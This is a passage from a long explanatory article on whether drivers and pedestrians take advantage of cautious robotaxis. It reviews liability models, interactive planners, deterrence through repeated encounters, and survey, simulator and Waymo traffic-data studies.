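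In the last row, a driver gets used to machines and then treats people the same way, which raises the risk in encounters with people from 0.30 to 0.46. If the habit carried over completely, machines would have to make up more than about 43% of this driver's encounters before the average risk fell below the original 0.30. Complete carry-over is an extreme case, because someone who seldom meets a machine has little chance to pick up the habit. But even partial carry-over would endanger people whom the machines don't protect, such as a cyclist on a street where robotaxis don't operate.

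Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, developed a much fuller model of moral hazard to study who should pay for crashes. In their hierarchical game, a lawmaker first decides how strictly to judge human drivers compared with automated vehicles. A single manufacturer then chooses how good its sensors will be, which fixes the level of care of every vehicle it makes. Human drivers choose last, knowing how careful the machines are.

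Drivers try to minimise the effort of taking care plus their share of any crash losses. The manufacturer does the same with the cost of its sensors, and the lawmaker tries to minimise the total for society. Crash losses follow a rule of comparative negligence, which divides them according to how far each side fell short. A driver with care *c*ₕ who crashes with an automated vehicle with care *c*ₐ pays the share

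(*k*/*c*ₕ) / (*k*/*c*ₕ + 1/*c*ₐ)

Here *k* is the standard of care for humans divided by the standard for machines. When *k* is 1, the two standards are the same, and a driver half as careful as the machine pays two-thirds of the loss.

Di and colleagues first kept *k* at 1 and raised the share of automated vehicles in traffic. As that share rose, the manufacturer had more crashes to pay for, so it bought better sensors, and drivers responded by taking less care around its vehicles. Both trends reversed slightly once automated vehicles made up more than 70% of traffic. Drivers always took less care around automated vehicles than around one another. Even so, the total crash rate and the total cost to society both fell as the share rose, as in the simple example.

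Stricter rules for machines can make the moral hazard worse. When the researchers held machines to a standard five times that for humans (*k* = 0.2), the vehicles became very careful and drivers became careless, whatever the share of automated vehicles on the road. The best rule was stricter for humans (*k* above 1) while automated vehicles were in the minority, and stricter for machines (*k* below 1) once they were in the majority. With machines in the majority, drivers took even less care under the best rule than under equal standards. The lawmaker in the model accepts some carelessness because taking care is a burden too. Di and colleagues therefore overstate what the rules achieved in their own examples when they conclude that well-designed liability rules are crucial for preventing moral hazard.

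The result also depends on the manufacturer's priorities. In one variation, the manufacturer cared much more about saving money on sensors and made vehicles that drove less carefully than people. Drivers then took more care around them, but the crash rate rose until automated vehicles made up about 40% of traffic. This combination was less safe than careless drivers among careful vehicles.

The sizes of these effects are not forecasts. Di and colleagues based the model's human crash rate on a study that recorded 69 crashes among 8,295 incidents, a ratio of 0.008, but they give it as 0.08. Their general result is more useful than the numbers, but it assumes that drivers always know whether they are facing a machine and that becoming laxer with machines does not change how they treat people. The second assumption excludes the carry-over that makes the last row of the table dangerous, so the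 model can't show that moral hazard is harmless to everyone.

### Who would actually push in

The argument about yielding also depends on people recognising the machine. If automated vehicles look like other cars, a driver can only go by the average chance that a car won't stop. With the earlier figures of 2% for human drivers and 0.01% for machines, that average drops below 0.5% only when machines make up more than about 75% of traffic. Volvo's plan to leave its cars unmarked could therefore have worked for a long time. The Drive reports that Millard-Ball allows for this in a paper, since pedestrians who can't tell the cars apart may keep waiting during a slow rollout of automated vehicles. Waymo's robotaxis lack this protection because their roof sensors make them easy to spot.

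People must also trust the machine to stop. In the LSE survey, 73% of drivers feared that automated vehicles could malfunction, and 60% thought that machines lacked the common sense needed to deal with human drivers. Someone with these doubts may see a robotaxi as riskier than an ordinary car and give it more room. People who meet robotaxis every day and see them stop each time will probably come to trust them more, so surveys from 2016 are a poor guide to how much people in San Francisco trust them now.

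But pedestrians will always need some caution, because Millard-Ball's pedestrians can cross safely only if the car has enough distance to stop. Even with firm braking, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 17 from 35 mph, not counting reaction time. However cautious its software is, the car can't stop in time for someone who steps out closer than that. Developers can also raise *q* by making their software more assertive, as Waymo has.

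The last assumption is that people feel no guilt about going first. The calculation includes only delays and crashes, but a driver who pushes in front of a robotaxi also makes its passengers and anyone queuing behind it wait. Laboratory games can test whether people feel less guilt about taking advantage of a machine than of a person. On the road, a little guilt would be enough to change the result. With *q* at 0.01%, going first saves an expected 4.9 seconds, so a driver who would give up 5 seconds to avoid feeling rude will wait.

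Many drivers let another car in at a merge, but that courtesy is a social norm, so it can fade. Drivers who regularly see others push in front of robotaxis without anyone honking may stop thinking of it as rude.

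## The case for machines that do not always give way

A driver who pushes in front of a robotaxi gains a few seconds and loses nothing. People who hold the third view think this is the main problem with cautious machines, because if a car gives way to everyone, people learn that they can take its turn without consequence. They want the car to stay safe but sometimes hold its place, or put people who push in at some disadvantage. Waymo's shift towards more assertive driving is a step in this direction.

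Robotics researchers came to a similar conclusion long before robotaxis were common, because robots that tried to keep out of everyone's way often got stuck.

### The freezing robot

A robot crossing a busy room has to predict where people will walk. Many planners predicted each person's path separately, then searched for a route that avoided everyone. Predictions further ahead were less certain, so the robot had to avoid a larger area around each person. In a crowd, these areas soon covered every way forward, and the robot stopped or made needless evasive moves. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot problem" in 2010.

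Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that even perfect prediction would not be enough to get a robot through a crowd. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, however accurate the predictions are. People get through crowds because they make room for one another, and the robots' planning software did not account for this. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

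Trautman's planner predicted the robot's path and the people's paths together, assuming that everyone would adjust a little to avoid a collision. Trautman compared it with other planners over a total of 488 runs in a Caltech cafeteria. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the planner did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that assumed no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The robot was therefore safer when its planner assumed that people would make some room. But this approach depended on people cooperating, and the planner had no way to handle someone who refused to move.

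### Planning for other people's reactions

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) applied a similar idea to driving. Earlier planners treated other drivers' movements as fixed, but a driver will often slow down for a car that starts to edge into the lane. The new planner first used examples of human driving to learn what drivers seem to want. It then predicted how a driver with those aims would respond to each move the car could make, and chose the move with the best result given that response. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game in which the car moves first.

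The planner found tactics that nobody had programmed into it, such as merging in front of a driver to slow the driver down and backing up slightly at an intersection to get the other car to go first. The same method can therefore produce pressure or courtesy, depending on the car's goal.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, added an estimate of how selfish each driver is. They used a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which expresses a person's concern for others as an angle φ. The driver tries to maximise

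(own reward) × cos φ + (other's reward) × sin φ

A driver at 0° cares only about their own result, and one at 45° cares equally about their own and the other party's. Suppose an automated vehicle wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver. Braking would delay the driver by 2 seconds and save the vehicle 10. The driver will brake if their angle is above about 11°.

The planner tracks how the oncoming car moves, compares this with how drivers at various angles would move, and picks the angle that fits best. It uses that angle to predict whether the driver will yield. On 92 merges recorded on an American highway, this method reduced prediction error by 25% compared with a model that ignored interaction. Assuming that all drivers were selfish reduced the error by only 5%.

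A car that can recognise a considerate driver no longer has to wait for everyone. But it still waits for selfish drivers, so anyone who knows how it works still has a reason to look selfish and push in.

### Drivers learn the tactics

These planners also assumed that a driver would respond to the same move the same way every time. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this with 45 people online and 10 in a simulator, who each met such a car 36 times. The car was designed to slow them down and did so at first, but by the end the online participants chose to pass it more often and the simulator drivers got further along the road. The online participants' choices did not change significantly at a roundabout, where people rarely yielded to the car even at the start.

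An assertive move can be a bluff. In one experiment, a drone tried to make people wait while it crossed their path, but always backed off once they came within a fixed distance. A drone that switched at random between bold and cautious crossings spent less time backing away over 25 encounters.

Sagheb and colleagues then built a car that accounted for how drivers would adapt to it. In tests with 20 participants, the car kept its influence on them through 30 encounters in each of two settings, and it had fewer collisions at the intersection than a car using the older kind of planner. Adding random noise to the older planner's movements didn't work nearly as well. But participants found the new car harder to predict, and predictability is one of the main benefits of sharing a street with robotaxis. A better design would be predictable about when it gives way.

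### What has succeeded these planners

Newer systems still account for how drivers react, but they learn much more from data. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that starts with learned predictions of where each vehicle will go, then repeatedly adjusts every vehicle's likely path in response to the others. It also checks whether real drivers' movements match the adjusted predictions. If they do, the car acts more decisively, and if not, it goes back to the original predictions and drives more conservatively. The planner beat earlier ones by 11% on a set of difficult simulated lane changes.

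Another approach is self-play, in which copies of the same software drive among one another in simulation and learn by trial and error. The software can pick up conventions that make no sense to people and miss rules that people take for granted. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that their software had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

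Waymo now trains its cars in simulated traffic that reacts to what they do, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). One model both predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's path, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A separate system checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. A design like this lets a car be assertive within those limits.

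The leader–follower game is only one of several models of how vehicles interact. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 12,000 encounters between vehicles in six sets of real traffic data. Depending on the location and the kind of encounter, the two vehicles changed speed almost simultaneously in 34–59% of cases, and one clearly changed first in 34–55%. An automated vehicle therefore can't assume that it will move first and the other driver will respond.

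### When the next meeting matters

The planners of the 2010s treated each encounter as a separate game. If the same two parties expect to meet again, each can use a conditional strategy, cooperating if the other cooperates and penalizing the other if it doesn't. The best-known example is tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move.

In the queue for the motorway exit, cutting in once against tit for tat gains a driver 1 point now, 4 instead of 3. At the next meeting the other side cuts in, and a driver who accepts this gets 0 instead of 3, after which both go back to waiting. If *w* is the chance that there will be a next meeting, waiting is the better choice when

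3*w* > 1, or *w* > 1/3

A driver who cuts in every time gets 4 once and then 1 at each later meeting, because the other side now cuts in too. When *w* is above one-third, this also does worse than waiting. More generally, a conditional strategy can deter someone if the loss at the next meeting, multiplied by the chance of that meeting, is greater than the immediate gain.

The broader result, which game theorists call the folk theorem, is that the threat of later punishment can sustain behaviour that benefits both sides. The outcome isn't necessarily fair, since threats can also sustain an arrangement in which one side always goes first.

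### The fleet as a repeat player

Two strangers in city traffic will probably never meet again, and wouldn't recognise each other if they did. But the cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software and can share information, so a driver who pushes in front of one on Monday and meets another on Tuesday is dealing with the same player.

Pushing in at the narrow gap saves the driver 5 seconds. The table shows how long a delay the driver would have to expect at the next meeting to make pushing in not worth it. The chances in the table are illustrative.

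| Other side | Chance of meeting again and being recognised | Delay needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| **Stranger** | 0.01% | 50,000 seconds (about 14 hours) |
| **Neighbour** | 50% | 10 seconds |
| **Fleet that recognises drivers** | 99% | 5.1 seconds |

The fleet also has more reason than an individual driver to hold its place. Suppose one robotaxi loses 20 seconds by doing so, but this deters a driver from pushing in front of the fleet's cars the next ten times. If each of those times would have caused a 5-second delay, the fleet loses 20 seconds and saves 50. A human driver would also lose the 20 seconds, but the savings would go to strangers.

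However, the fleet can treat people according to their records only if it can identify them, for example by number plate, which pedestrians don't have. Without identification, it can still build a general reputation for firmness. Visitors who seldom meet the fleet also have little to lose from how it treats them next time.

The fleet must also judge correctly who was at fault. A car that retaliated after an encounter like the 2016 collision between Waymo's test car and a bus would be punishing a misunderstanding. If the other side also played tit for tat, one mistake could start a long series of reprisals.

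### Ways to make pushing in costly

The crudest deterrent would be a car that might not stop. Hitting someone on purpose is illegal, and few people would believe that a company would do it with passengers on board. Even a small risk of collision would be unsafe across a fleet. In the earlier example, drivers would start waiting only if the chance of the car not stopping was above 0.5%. At that rate, there would be about 50 crashes for every 10,000 drivers who pushed in anyway.

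Closing a gap early is milder, because it removes the opportunity while everyone still has time to stop. At 36 km/h, a two-second headway leaves 20 metres, which is plenty of room for another car. A one-second headway leaves 10 metres, and far fewer drivers would try to merge. In the interview study *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), other drivers took the long following distances of partly automated cars as chances to merge. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers in a simulator also reacted differently to cars that yielded and cars that didn't.

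Honking at a driver causes them only some embarrassment, but it can show them what they did wrong. Traffic codes commonly reserve the horn for warnings, so a robotaxi could not freely use it to scold people. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, combined the horn with a delay in an online game. Participants drove across a one-lane bridge 20 times, facing a virtual self-driving car coming from the other side, and earned more the faster they crossed. The car nearer the bridge had the right of way, but the self-driving car would back off if a participant drove onto the bridge anyway.

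For some participants, the car honked when they did this and then punished them in the next round by crossing first and blocking the bridge for 18 seconds. If they behaved, it went back to cooperating. In the simplified game the researchers used to design the punishment, going first was worth about 2 cents more than waiting, while the punishment cost a driver 8 to 10 cents. Since a next round was nearly certain, the punishment easily met the condition for deterrence.

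About 15% of participants never pushed in. Of the rest, all 16 who faced an always-cautious car pushed in more than once, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced the conditional one. Those 17 needed more than one punishment or didn't respond to it, while the other 14 stopped after the first. The experiment can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. Cooper and colleagues noticed that without honking, people didn't understand why the car behaved as it did.

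On a real street, blocking the way would also hold up the robotaxi's passengers and everyone queuing behind. Reporting offences to the authorities avoids this, and the penalty need not be frequent. If a driver values time at $20 an hour, saving 5 seconds is worth about 3 cents. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 fine has an expected cost of 10 cents, so a driver who did this sum would wait. Any chance above 1 in 3,600 would be enough.

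Real drivers may not make this calculation. Someone who pushes in twice a day would have a 48% chance of going a year without a fine, and might reasonably conclude that nobody was enforcing the rule. The city would have to publicise the fines for them to work. It also could not fine drivers for the many small discourtesies that break no law, only for offences such as ignoring a right of way.

### Safety margins, cameras and resentment

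The shorter headway that discourages a cut-in also halves the time available to react if the car in front brakes. More generally, as Valiente and colleagues point out, moves that depend on another driver's cooperation bring larger rewards but make a crash more likely if that driver doesn't cooperate. For this reason, their software rules out high-risk moves.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how assertive driving can cause collisions. Software that learned only by self-play drove through narrow gaps and caused a collision in 2.1% of simulated drives among recorded human traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data made it more likely to wait and cut the rate to 0.7%. It still covered nearly all of its route in the time allowed, so the extra aggression had brought little benefit. However, the recorded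 drivers could not react, so the test was harsher than a real street for any car that relied on others to make room.

Supporters of firmness can reply that a car can keep its safety margins if it yields first and the penalty comes later. This raises the privacy objection. To treat drivers according to their past behaviour, a fleet would have to store their number plates and record where and when it met them. Doing the same for pedestrians would probably mean recognising faces. Reporting individual offences requires less data, because the company could delete footage of everyone else, but people might still object to taxis that double as police cameras. The company would also be accusing people in disputes it was involved in, so someone independent would have to review the evidence.

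People may also resent being punished by a machine. In the bridge experiment, 85% of those who faced the punishing car called its driving fair, compared with 91% of those who faced the cautious car, a difference that was not significant. Those who faced the punishing car were also more likely to call their own driving fair (73%, compared with 32% in the other group). This is encouraging, but only a few cents were at stake, and the punishment always came directly after the offence. A fine that arrives weeks later may cause less anger at the robotaxi, but it is also less likely to remind the driver of what happened at the narrow gap.

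## Do drivers and pedestrians take more liberties with automated vehicles?

The case for more assertive robotaxis rests on the assumption that people already push in front of automated vehicles more than in front of one another. Researchers have tested this by asking people what they would do, watching them in simulators and on a test road, and analyzing recordings of real traffic. The surveys mostly suggest that the assumption is right, but they are the weakest evidence. The traffic recordings are stronger evidence, and some support the assumption while others contradict it.

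### What people say they would do

Peng Liu, a human factors researcher at Zhejiang University, has run several surveys on this question with colleagues and describes four of them in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022). In one, 495 drivers in China and 503 in South Korea read 11 traffic scenarios and rated how likely they were to behave aggressively, on a scale from 1 to 10. Those told that the other car was automated reported a greater intention to bully it than those told that it had a human driver. Dislike of the technology explains little of this, because a favourable attitude to automated vehicles correlated only weakly with the intention to bully them (−0.09).

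The questionnaire defined bullying broadly, as any improper or violent behaviour meant to damage another vehicle or get in its way. In one scenario, a slow car is ahead in the middle of three lanes, and the respondent can overtake it on the right. Overtaking this way may be bad manners, but the slow car doesn't have to brake or give way. So a driver who would do this to an automated car is not necessarily willing to exploit its caution.

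When Liu and a colleague asked about politeness instead, drivers said they would be as courteous and patient with automated cars as with ordinary ones. The researchers asked how likely drivers were to be considerate in nine everyday situations, such as following another car. They got the same result when they asked about impolite behaviour in a second version of the survey. Liu suggests that people may apply their usual etiquette to automated cars in ordinary driving, or that the survey did not make the type of car noticeable enough to affect their answers.

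People may also condemn aggression less when the victim is a machine. In *Is it OK to bully automated cars?* (Liu, Zhai and Li, 2022), 956 participants watched a video, filmed from inside a car, in which the car ahead suddenly braked hard. Those who learned that the car behind was automated judged the braking less harshly than those who thought a human was driving it, at least when the questions reminded them who the victim was. If drivers feel the same way on the road, guilt will do less to stop them from driving aggressively around a robotaxi than around a human driver.

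Two other studies suggest that aggressive drivers account for much of the difference. In *Driving Next to Automated Vehicles*, Zhang, Ling and Awad (2023) had people play online traffic versions of the chicken game and of a public goods game, in which everyone benefits if all contribute but each person does better by holding back. Aggressive drivers and people under time pressure made more aggressive choices. Aggressive and conservative drivers differed in how they responded to the other vehicle being automated.

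Ma and Zhang, in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, showed 36 drivers scenes recorded in a driving simulator. The drivers first watched the automated cars drive cautiously, for example by waiting three seconds after a light turned green. They then made four decisions, such as whether to turn left across the path of an oncoming car about seven seconds away. In these scenes the automated and human-driven cars moved at the same speeds, and the video stopped before either showed what it would do. The 12 aggressive drivers had 2.6 times higher odds of choosing the aggressive option when the other car was automated. Moderate and defensive drivers showed no significant difference.

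That finding is fragile. Across all 36 drivers, the type of car made no significant difference, and its effect did not differ significantly between the three groups. The result for aggressive drivers only just reached significance, and it is based on four choices by each of 12 people.

For *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles*, Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026) surveyed 407 drivers in Changsha, China, in November 2023. Most were under 31. They imagined approaching a junction without traffic lights at 40 km/h while an automated car approached from the right. Chinese law gives priority to the car on the right, so the researchers counted going first as bullying. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average intention to go first ranged from 2.40 among drivers over 40 to 2.76 among those aged 31 to 40, so every age group leaned slightly towards waiting. About 29%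 believed that the automated car would take evasive action if they went first. Drivers were less inclined to go first if the automated car had sent their car a request to pass.

Wang and colleagues conclude that social norms are the main reason drivers bully automated vehicles. Their measure of what other people expect predicted the intention to go first far better than fear of a collision did. If they are right, pushing in could spread quickly once people saw others doing it. But the measure consisted of two questions, which asked whether drivers would go first if a passenger told them to and if a passenger objected. Both come close to asking whether they would go first at all, so it isn't surprising that the answers matched. The survey also had no version with a human driver in the other car, so it can't show that people treat machines differently.

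### Simulators and a test road

In a simulator, drivers have to act instead of predicting how they would act. The British research organisation TRL ran one of the earlier simulator studies, using a virtual copy of the Greenwich Peninsula in London. Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don’t ‘bully’ autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports that most participants overtook and pulled out much as usual, whatever share of the traffic was automated. A small number pulled out into smaller gaps at junctions when more of the traffic was automated, but they did not necessarily favour gaps in front of automated vehicles.

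Nick Reed of TRL thought that people found the automated vehicles hard to recognise or did not yet understand how they behaved. Drivers need to recognise an automated vehicle and understand its behaviour to take advantage of it, so the study mainly shows how people drive before they have learned anything about these vehicles. Some participants did say they felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated vehicle.

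Drivers who know that automated vehicles drive defensively can take advantage of this when they are in a hurry. Trende and colleagues gave 17 drivers this knowledge in a 2019 German simulator study. According to Ma and Zhang, the drivers merged into smaller gaps in front of automated vehicles when they were under time pressure, but showed no significant difference when they were not. This fits the idea that people take liberties to save time.

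Drivers also respond to how a machine drives. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections*, studied drivers pulling out at a simulated T-junction. They estimated the critical gap, roughly the smallest gap a driver will accept. When drivers could recognise the automated vehicles, they needed larger gaps in front of aggressive ones than in front of defensive ones. They apparently judged the vehicles by how they drove, rather than assuming that every automated vehicle would give way.

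Another simulator study, *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, used automated vehicles that were more defensive than human drivers, less defensive, or similar to them. Traffic forecasts that ignored how people adjusted to these vehicles underestimated delays on the minor road by up to 75%. Pushing in more would normally have shortened those delays, so in some of this traffic people probably passed up gaps they would otherwise have taken.

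In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), Soni, Reddy and colleagues tested 18 men on a quiet road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. Each participant sat in his own car beside the road while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h. He lowered his hand at the last moment he would still be willing to pull out in front of it. In some runs the Prius had a fake sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side. The same professional driver drove it every time, keeping his hands low on the steering wheel when it was supposed to be automated.

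The participants accepted significantly smaller gaps when they thought the Prius was driving itself. Partway through, some read that it drove very safely and could accurately predict what other road users would do. Their average critical gap in front of the supposedly automated car then fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6, or from about 98 metres to 84. Others read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their gaps did not change significantly. Later in each run, participants overtook the Prius, and they left less space when moving back in front of it if they believed it was automated.

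Since the car drove the same way in both roles, the difference came from what people believed about it. But lowering a hand is much less risky than pulling out. Each man also did a practice run with the apparently human-driven Prius before three more runs with it in that role. Soni and colleagues count 69 valid gaps for the apparently human-driven car, but three runs by 18 people could supply only 54, so they must have included the practice runs. If participants became bolder as they got used to the task, practice could explain part of the difference.

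### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the most direct measurement on real roads. It uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of short recordings in which Waymo's cars track the traffic around them. Waymo's researchers described the dataset in 2021, so most of the drivers in it probably had little experience with robotaxis.

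The researchers searched 25,906 recordings for cars that moved in from the next lane less than 25 metres ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars within 75 metres of it. For each cut-in, they measured the gap between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the car behind as the first car crossed into the lane.

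| Gap at entry | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 5 m** | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| **5 to 10 m** | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| **10 m or more** | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| **Median** | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |

When drivers cut in, the median gap was 2 metres smaller in front of the Waymo car than in front of human-driven cars. The gap was under 10 metres in 68.0% of cut-ins in front of the Waymo, compared with 51.8% for human-driven cars. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the two sets of gaps overlapped a lot. In a random pair of cut-ins, one in front of each kind of car, the gap would be smaller in front of the Waymo about 57% of the time.

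Cars cutting in front of the Waymo were going faster, at a median of 51.7 km/h compared with 37.7 km/h in other cut-ins, which might have explained the result. Alhuraish and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases in which the car behind was doing between 40 and 65 km/h, and most of the difference remained. The median gaps were 7.51 metres for 291 Waymo cut-ins and 9.25 metres for 1,007 others. At 50 km/h, these are about 0.54 and 0.67 seconds, both very short.

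These figures are the best evidence that drivers take more liberties with robotaxis, but in the same study the tightest cut-ins, with gaps under 5 metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo. We would expect the opposite if drivers thought they could get away with anything. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking prevents such small gaps from lasting, but that can't fully explain the difference, because they measured the gap as the other car entered the lane, when the Waymo had had little time to react.

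It also matters whether the cars were getting closer together. A car that cuts in 7 metres ahead and pulls away is much less of a threat than one that cuts in and slows down. In 91.4% of the Waymo cut-ins, the researchers could not calculate a time to collision because the gap was not closing. The car cutting in was typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h for human-driven cars. The gap grows when the car in front is faster, but Alhuraish and colleagues describe the larger difference as a higher closing speed and take it as a sign of exploitation. At those speeds, the typical gap in front of the Waymo would match the typical gap in front of a human driver in a little over two seconds.

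The article is inconsistent on this point, though. One passage describes the Waymo as at least as fast as the car cutting in, which would mean the gaps were steady or closing. In the one cut-in the researchers replay in detail, the Waymo was closing in at 3 metres a second, so by their own count the example is not typical.

The reported distances are also inconsistent. The researchers define the minimum distance as the smallest space between the bumpers during the whole lane change, including the moment of entry, so it can't be larger than the gap at entry. Yet the median minimum distance is 12.10 metres for the Waymo cut-ins and 13.21 for the others, several metres more than the median gaps at entry. This could be because they measured one of these distances between the centres of the cars, which would add roughly a car's length. If the minimum distance is the more reliable figure, the difference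 between the two groups is about 1 metre instead of 2.

The lane changes are also suspiciously quick, with a median of 0.6 seconds, just above the 0.5-second minimum for an event to count. That may be partly because the researchers started timing when the car crossed into the lane. But a car can hardly settle into the middle of a lane that fast, so some of the events may be tracking errors or bends in the road. Such errors might not be equally common for the Waymo, which records its own position, and for the cars it tracked from a distance.

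### Exploiting the car or judging it correctly

Even if the 2-metre difference is real, it could have two explanations, according to Alhuraish and colleagues. Drivers may deliberately take gaps in front of a robotaxi because they know it won't speed up or honk to keep them out. Or, in what the researchers call recalibration, drivers may have unconsciously learned that it brakes smoothly and reliably, and so correctly see a smaller gap as safe.

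A driver can judge correctly and still exploit the robotaxi, as the driver at the narrow gap did. Whether the robotaxi loses something matters more. A driver who slips into a 7-metre gap and pulls away barely affects the robotaxi, but one who makes it brake has gained by slowing it down.

On this test, the recorded cut-ins look fairly harmless. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo typically slowed by 2.4 km/h and a human-driven car by 1.4 km/h. Those are average braking rates of about 0.3 and 0.2 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. The Waymo may have slowed more simply because its software was restoring a longer gap than a human driver would want.

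The Waymo's longer following distance may also have helped create the small gaps, as Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, the study includes only successful cut-ins, so it misses attempts that human drivers may have blocked by speeding up. If human drivers block more of the tight attempts than robotaxis do, the successful cut-ins in front of human drivers will have larger gaps on average, even if people try equally often with both.

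Researchers could separate these explanations with better comparisons. Alhuraish and colleagues propose using human-driven cars fitted with instruments. If some of their drivers kept the same distance as a robotaxi and braked as smoothly, researchers could see whether people cut in just as closely in front of them. If people did, they would be responding to careful driving, but if they left the human drivers more room, something about the robotaxi would be making them bolder. Recordings of the gaps that drivers turned down would also help, by showing how often drivers had the chance to cut in and chose not to.

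A software change could provide another test. Suppose Waymo's cars remained just as good at avoiding collisions but made room for others less often. Drivers who had only judged the cars to be safe would have little reason to behave differently when there was already a gap, but those who had relied on the cars to make room would have to wait.

### Gentler lane changes and pressure at stop signs

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, analysed 7,636 lane changes from the same Waymo dataset and got a different impression. They used an algorithm to sort the lane-changing cars into two groups by how they moved, and labelled one group "defective", in the game-theory sense of not cooperating. The cars in that group changed lanes faster and at sharper angles, accelerated harder and gained more speed.

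By their counts, human drivers behaved this way in 659 of 1,706 lane changes (38.6%) in front of a Waymo and 2,328 of 5,397 (43.1%) in front of human-driven cars. People therefore changed lanes slightly more gently in front of the robotaxis. This doesn't contradict the gap measurements, because distance wasn't a factor in the sorting, and a driver can move smoothly into a small space. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers generally barge in front of robotaxis.

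The Waymos were somewhat more accommodating than human drivers. When another car moved in ahead, 33.1% of Waymos responded in a way Chung and colleagues labelled cooperative, mainly by slowing down, compared with 26.1% of human drivers. Lane changes in this data took about four seconds on average, which is another reason to doubt the 0.6-second median. Chung and colleagues caution that the dataset contains inaccuracies and present their work mainly as a demonstration of the method.

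They also estimated what the drivers stood to gain in each case. By these estimates, only about 4% of lane changes presented a social dilemma to the driver changing lanes, and almost none were chicken games. So in most cases, neither driver had to lose out for the other to get through. A narrow gap or a stop sign, where only one car can go first, is a better place to look for exploitation.

In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) compared about 2,600 encounters at junctions with a stop sign on every approach. The recordings came from Waymo and from Lyft, whose automated test cars drove in Palo Alto, California. Lyft's cars were more timid than Waymo's. When a human driver crossed ahead of a Lyft car, the Lyft reached the point where their paths crossed an average of 7.4 seconds later, compared with 5.3 seconds for a Waymo and 4–5 seconds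 when both drivers were human.

The researchers conclude that people took advantage of Lyft's cars more often than Waymo's. They tracked which car would have arrived first if both had kept their speed. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had more often been on course to arrive second, so they had apparently taken the lead during the approach. The Waymo encounters showed no such pattern.

They also calculated how hard the second car would have had to brake to avoid a collision.

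| Car that went second, after a human driver | Paths crossed | Paths merged |
|---|---|---|
| **Waymo** | 0.39 m/s² | 0.38 m/s² |
| **Human driver, Waymo recordings** | 0.53 m/s² | 0.58 m/s² |
| **Lyft** | 0.65 m/s² | 0.54 m/s² |
| **Human driver, Lyft recordings** | 0.61 m/s² | 0.59 m/s² |

Lyft's cars came under more pressure than Waymo's, but not clearly more than human drivers in the same recordings, and the two companies recorded in different cities. People may have gone ahead of the Lyft cars because the cars were slow to take their turn. When a car hesitates at a stop sign, another driver may go first out of impatience or because they reasonably think it is waiting. The data don't show which, but either would delay the robotaxi's passengers.

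Human drivers also followed automated cars more closely through the junction. They reached the crossing point an average of 3.9 seconds after a Lyft car had crossed, compared with 4.7 seconds after another human driver. The difference for Waymo was smaller and not statistically significant. Rahmani and colleagues suspect the cause is confusion, because drivers who can't tell whether an automated car is going or yielding may brake late. Some close encounters that look like drivers pressuring the automated car may therefore be misunderstandings.

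### Pedestrians and cyclists

There is less evidence on pedestrians, although Millard-Ball's original prediction was about them. Soni and colleagues reviewed the research on pedestrians and cyclists and found no agreement on whether recognising an automated vehicle changes how people behave around it.

In an experiment published in 2018, Palmeiro and colleagues tested when 24 pedestrians would cross in front of a car on a closed road. Someone in the passenger seat secretly drove the car with a joystick. The person in the driver's seat sometimes read a newspaper, and in some runs signs on the car announced that it was self-driving. About half the participants believed that it drove itself at least some of the time, but the smallest gap in which participants would cross did not differ significantly with how the car was presented.

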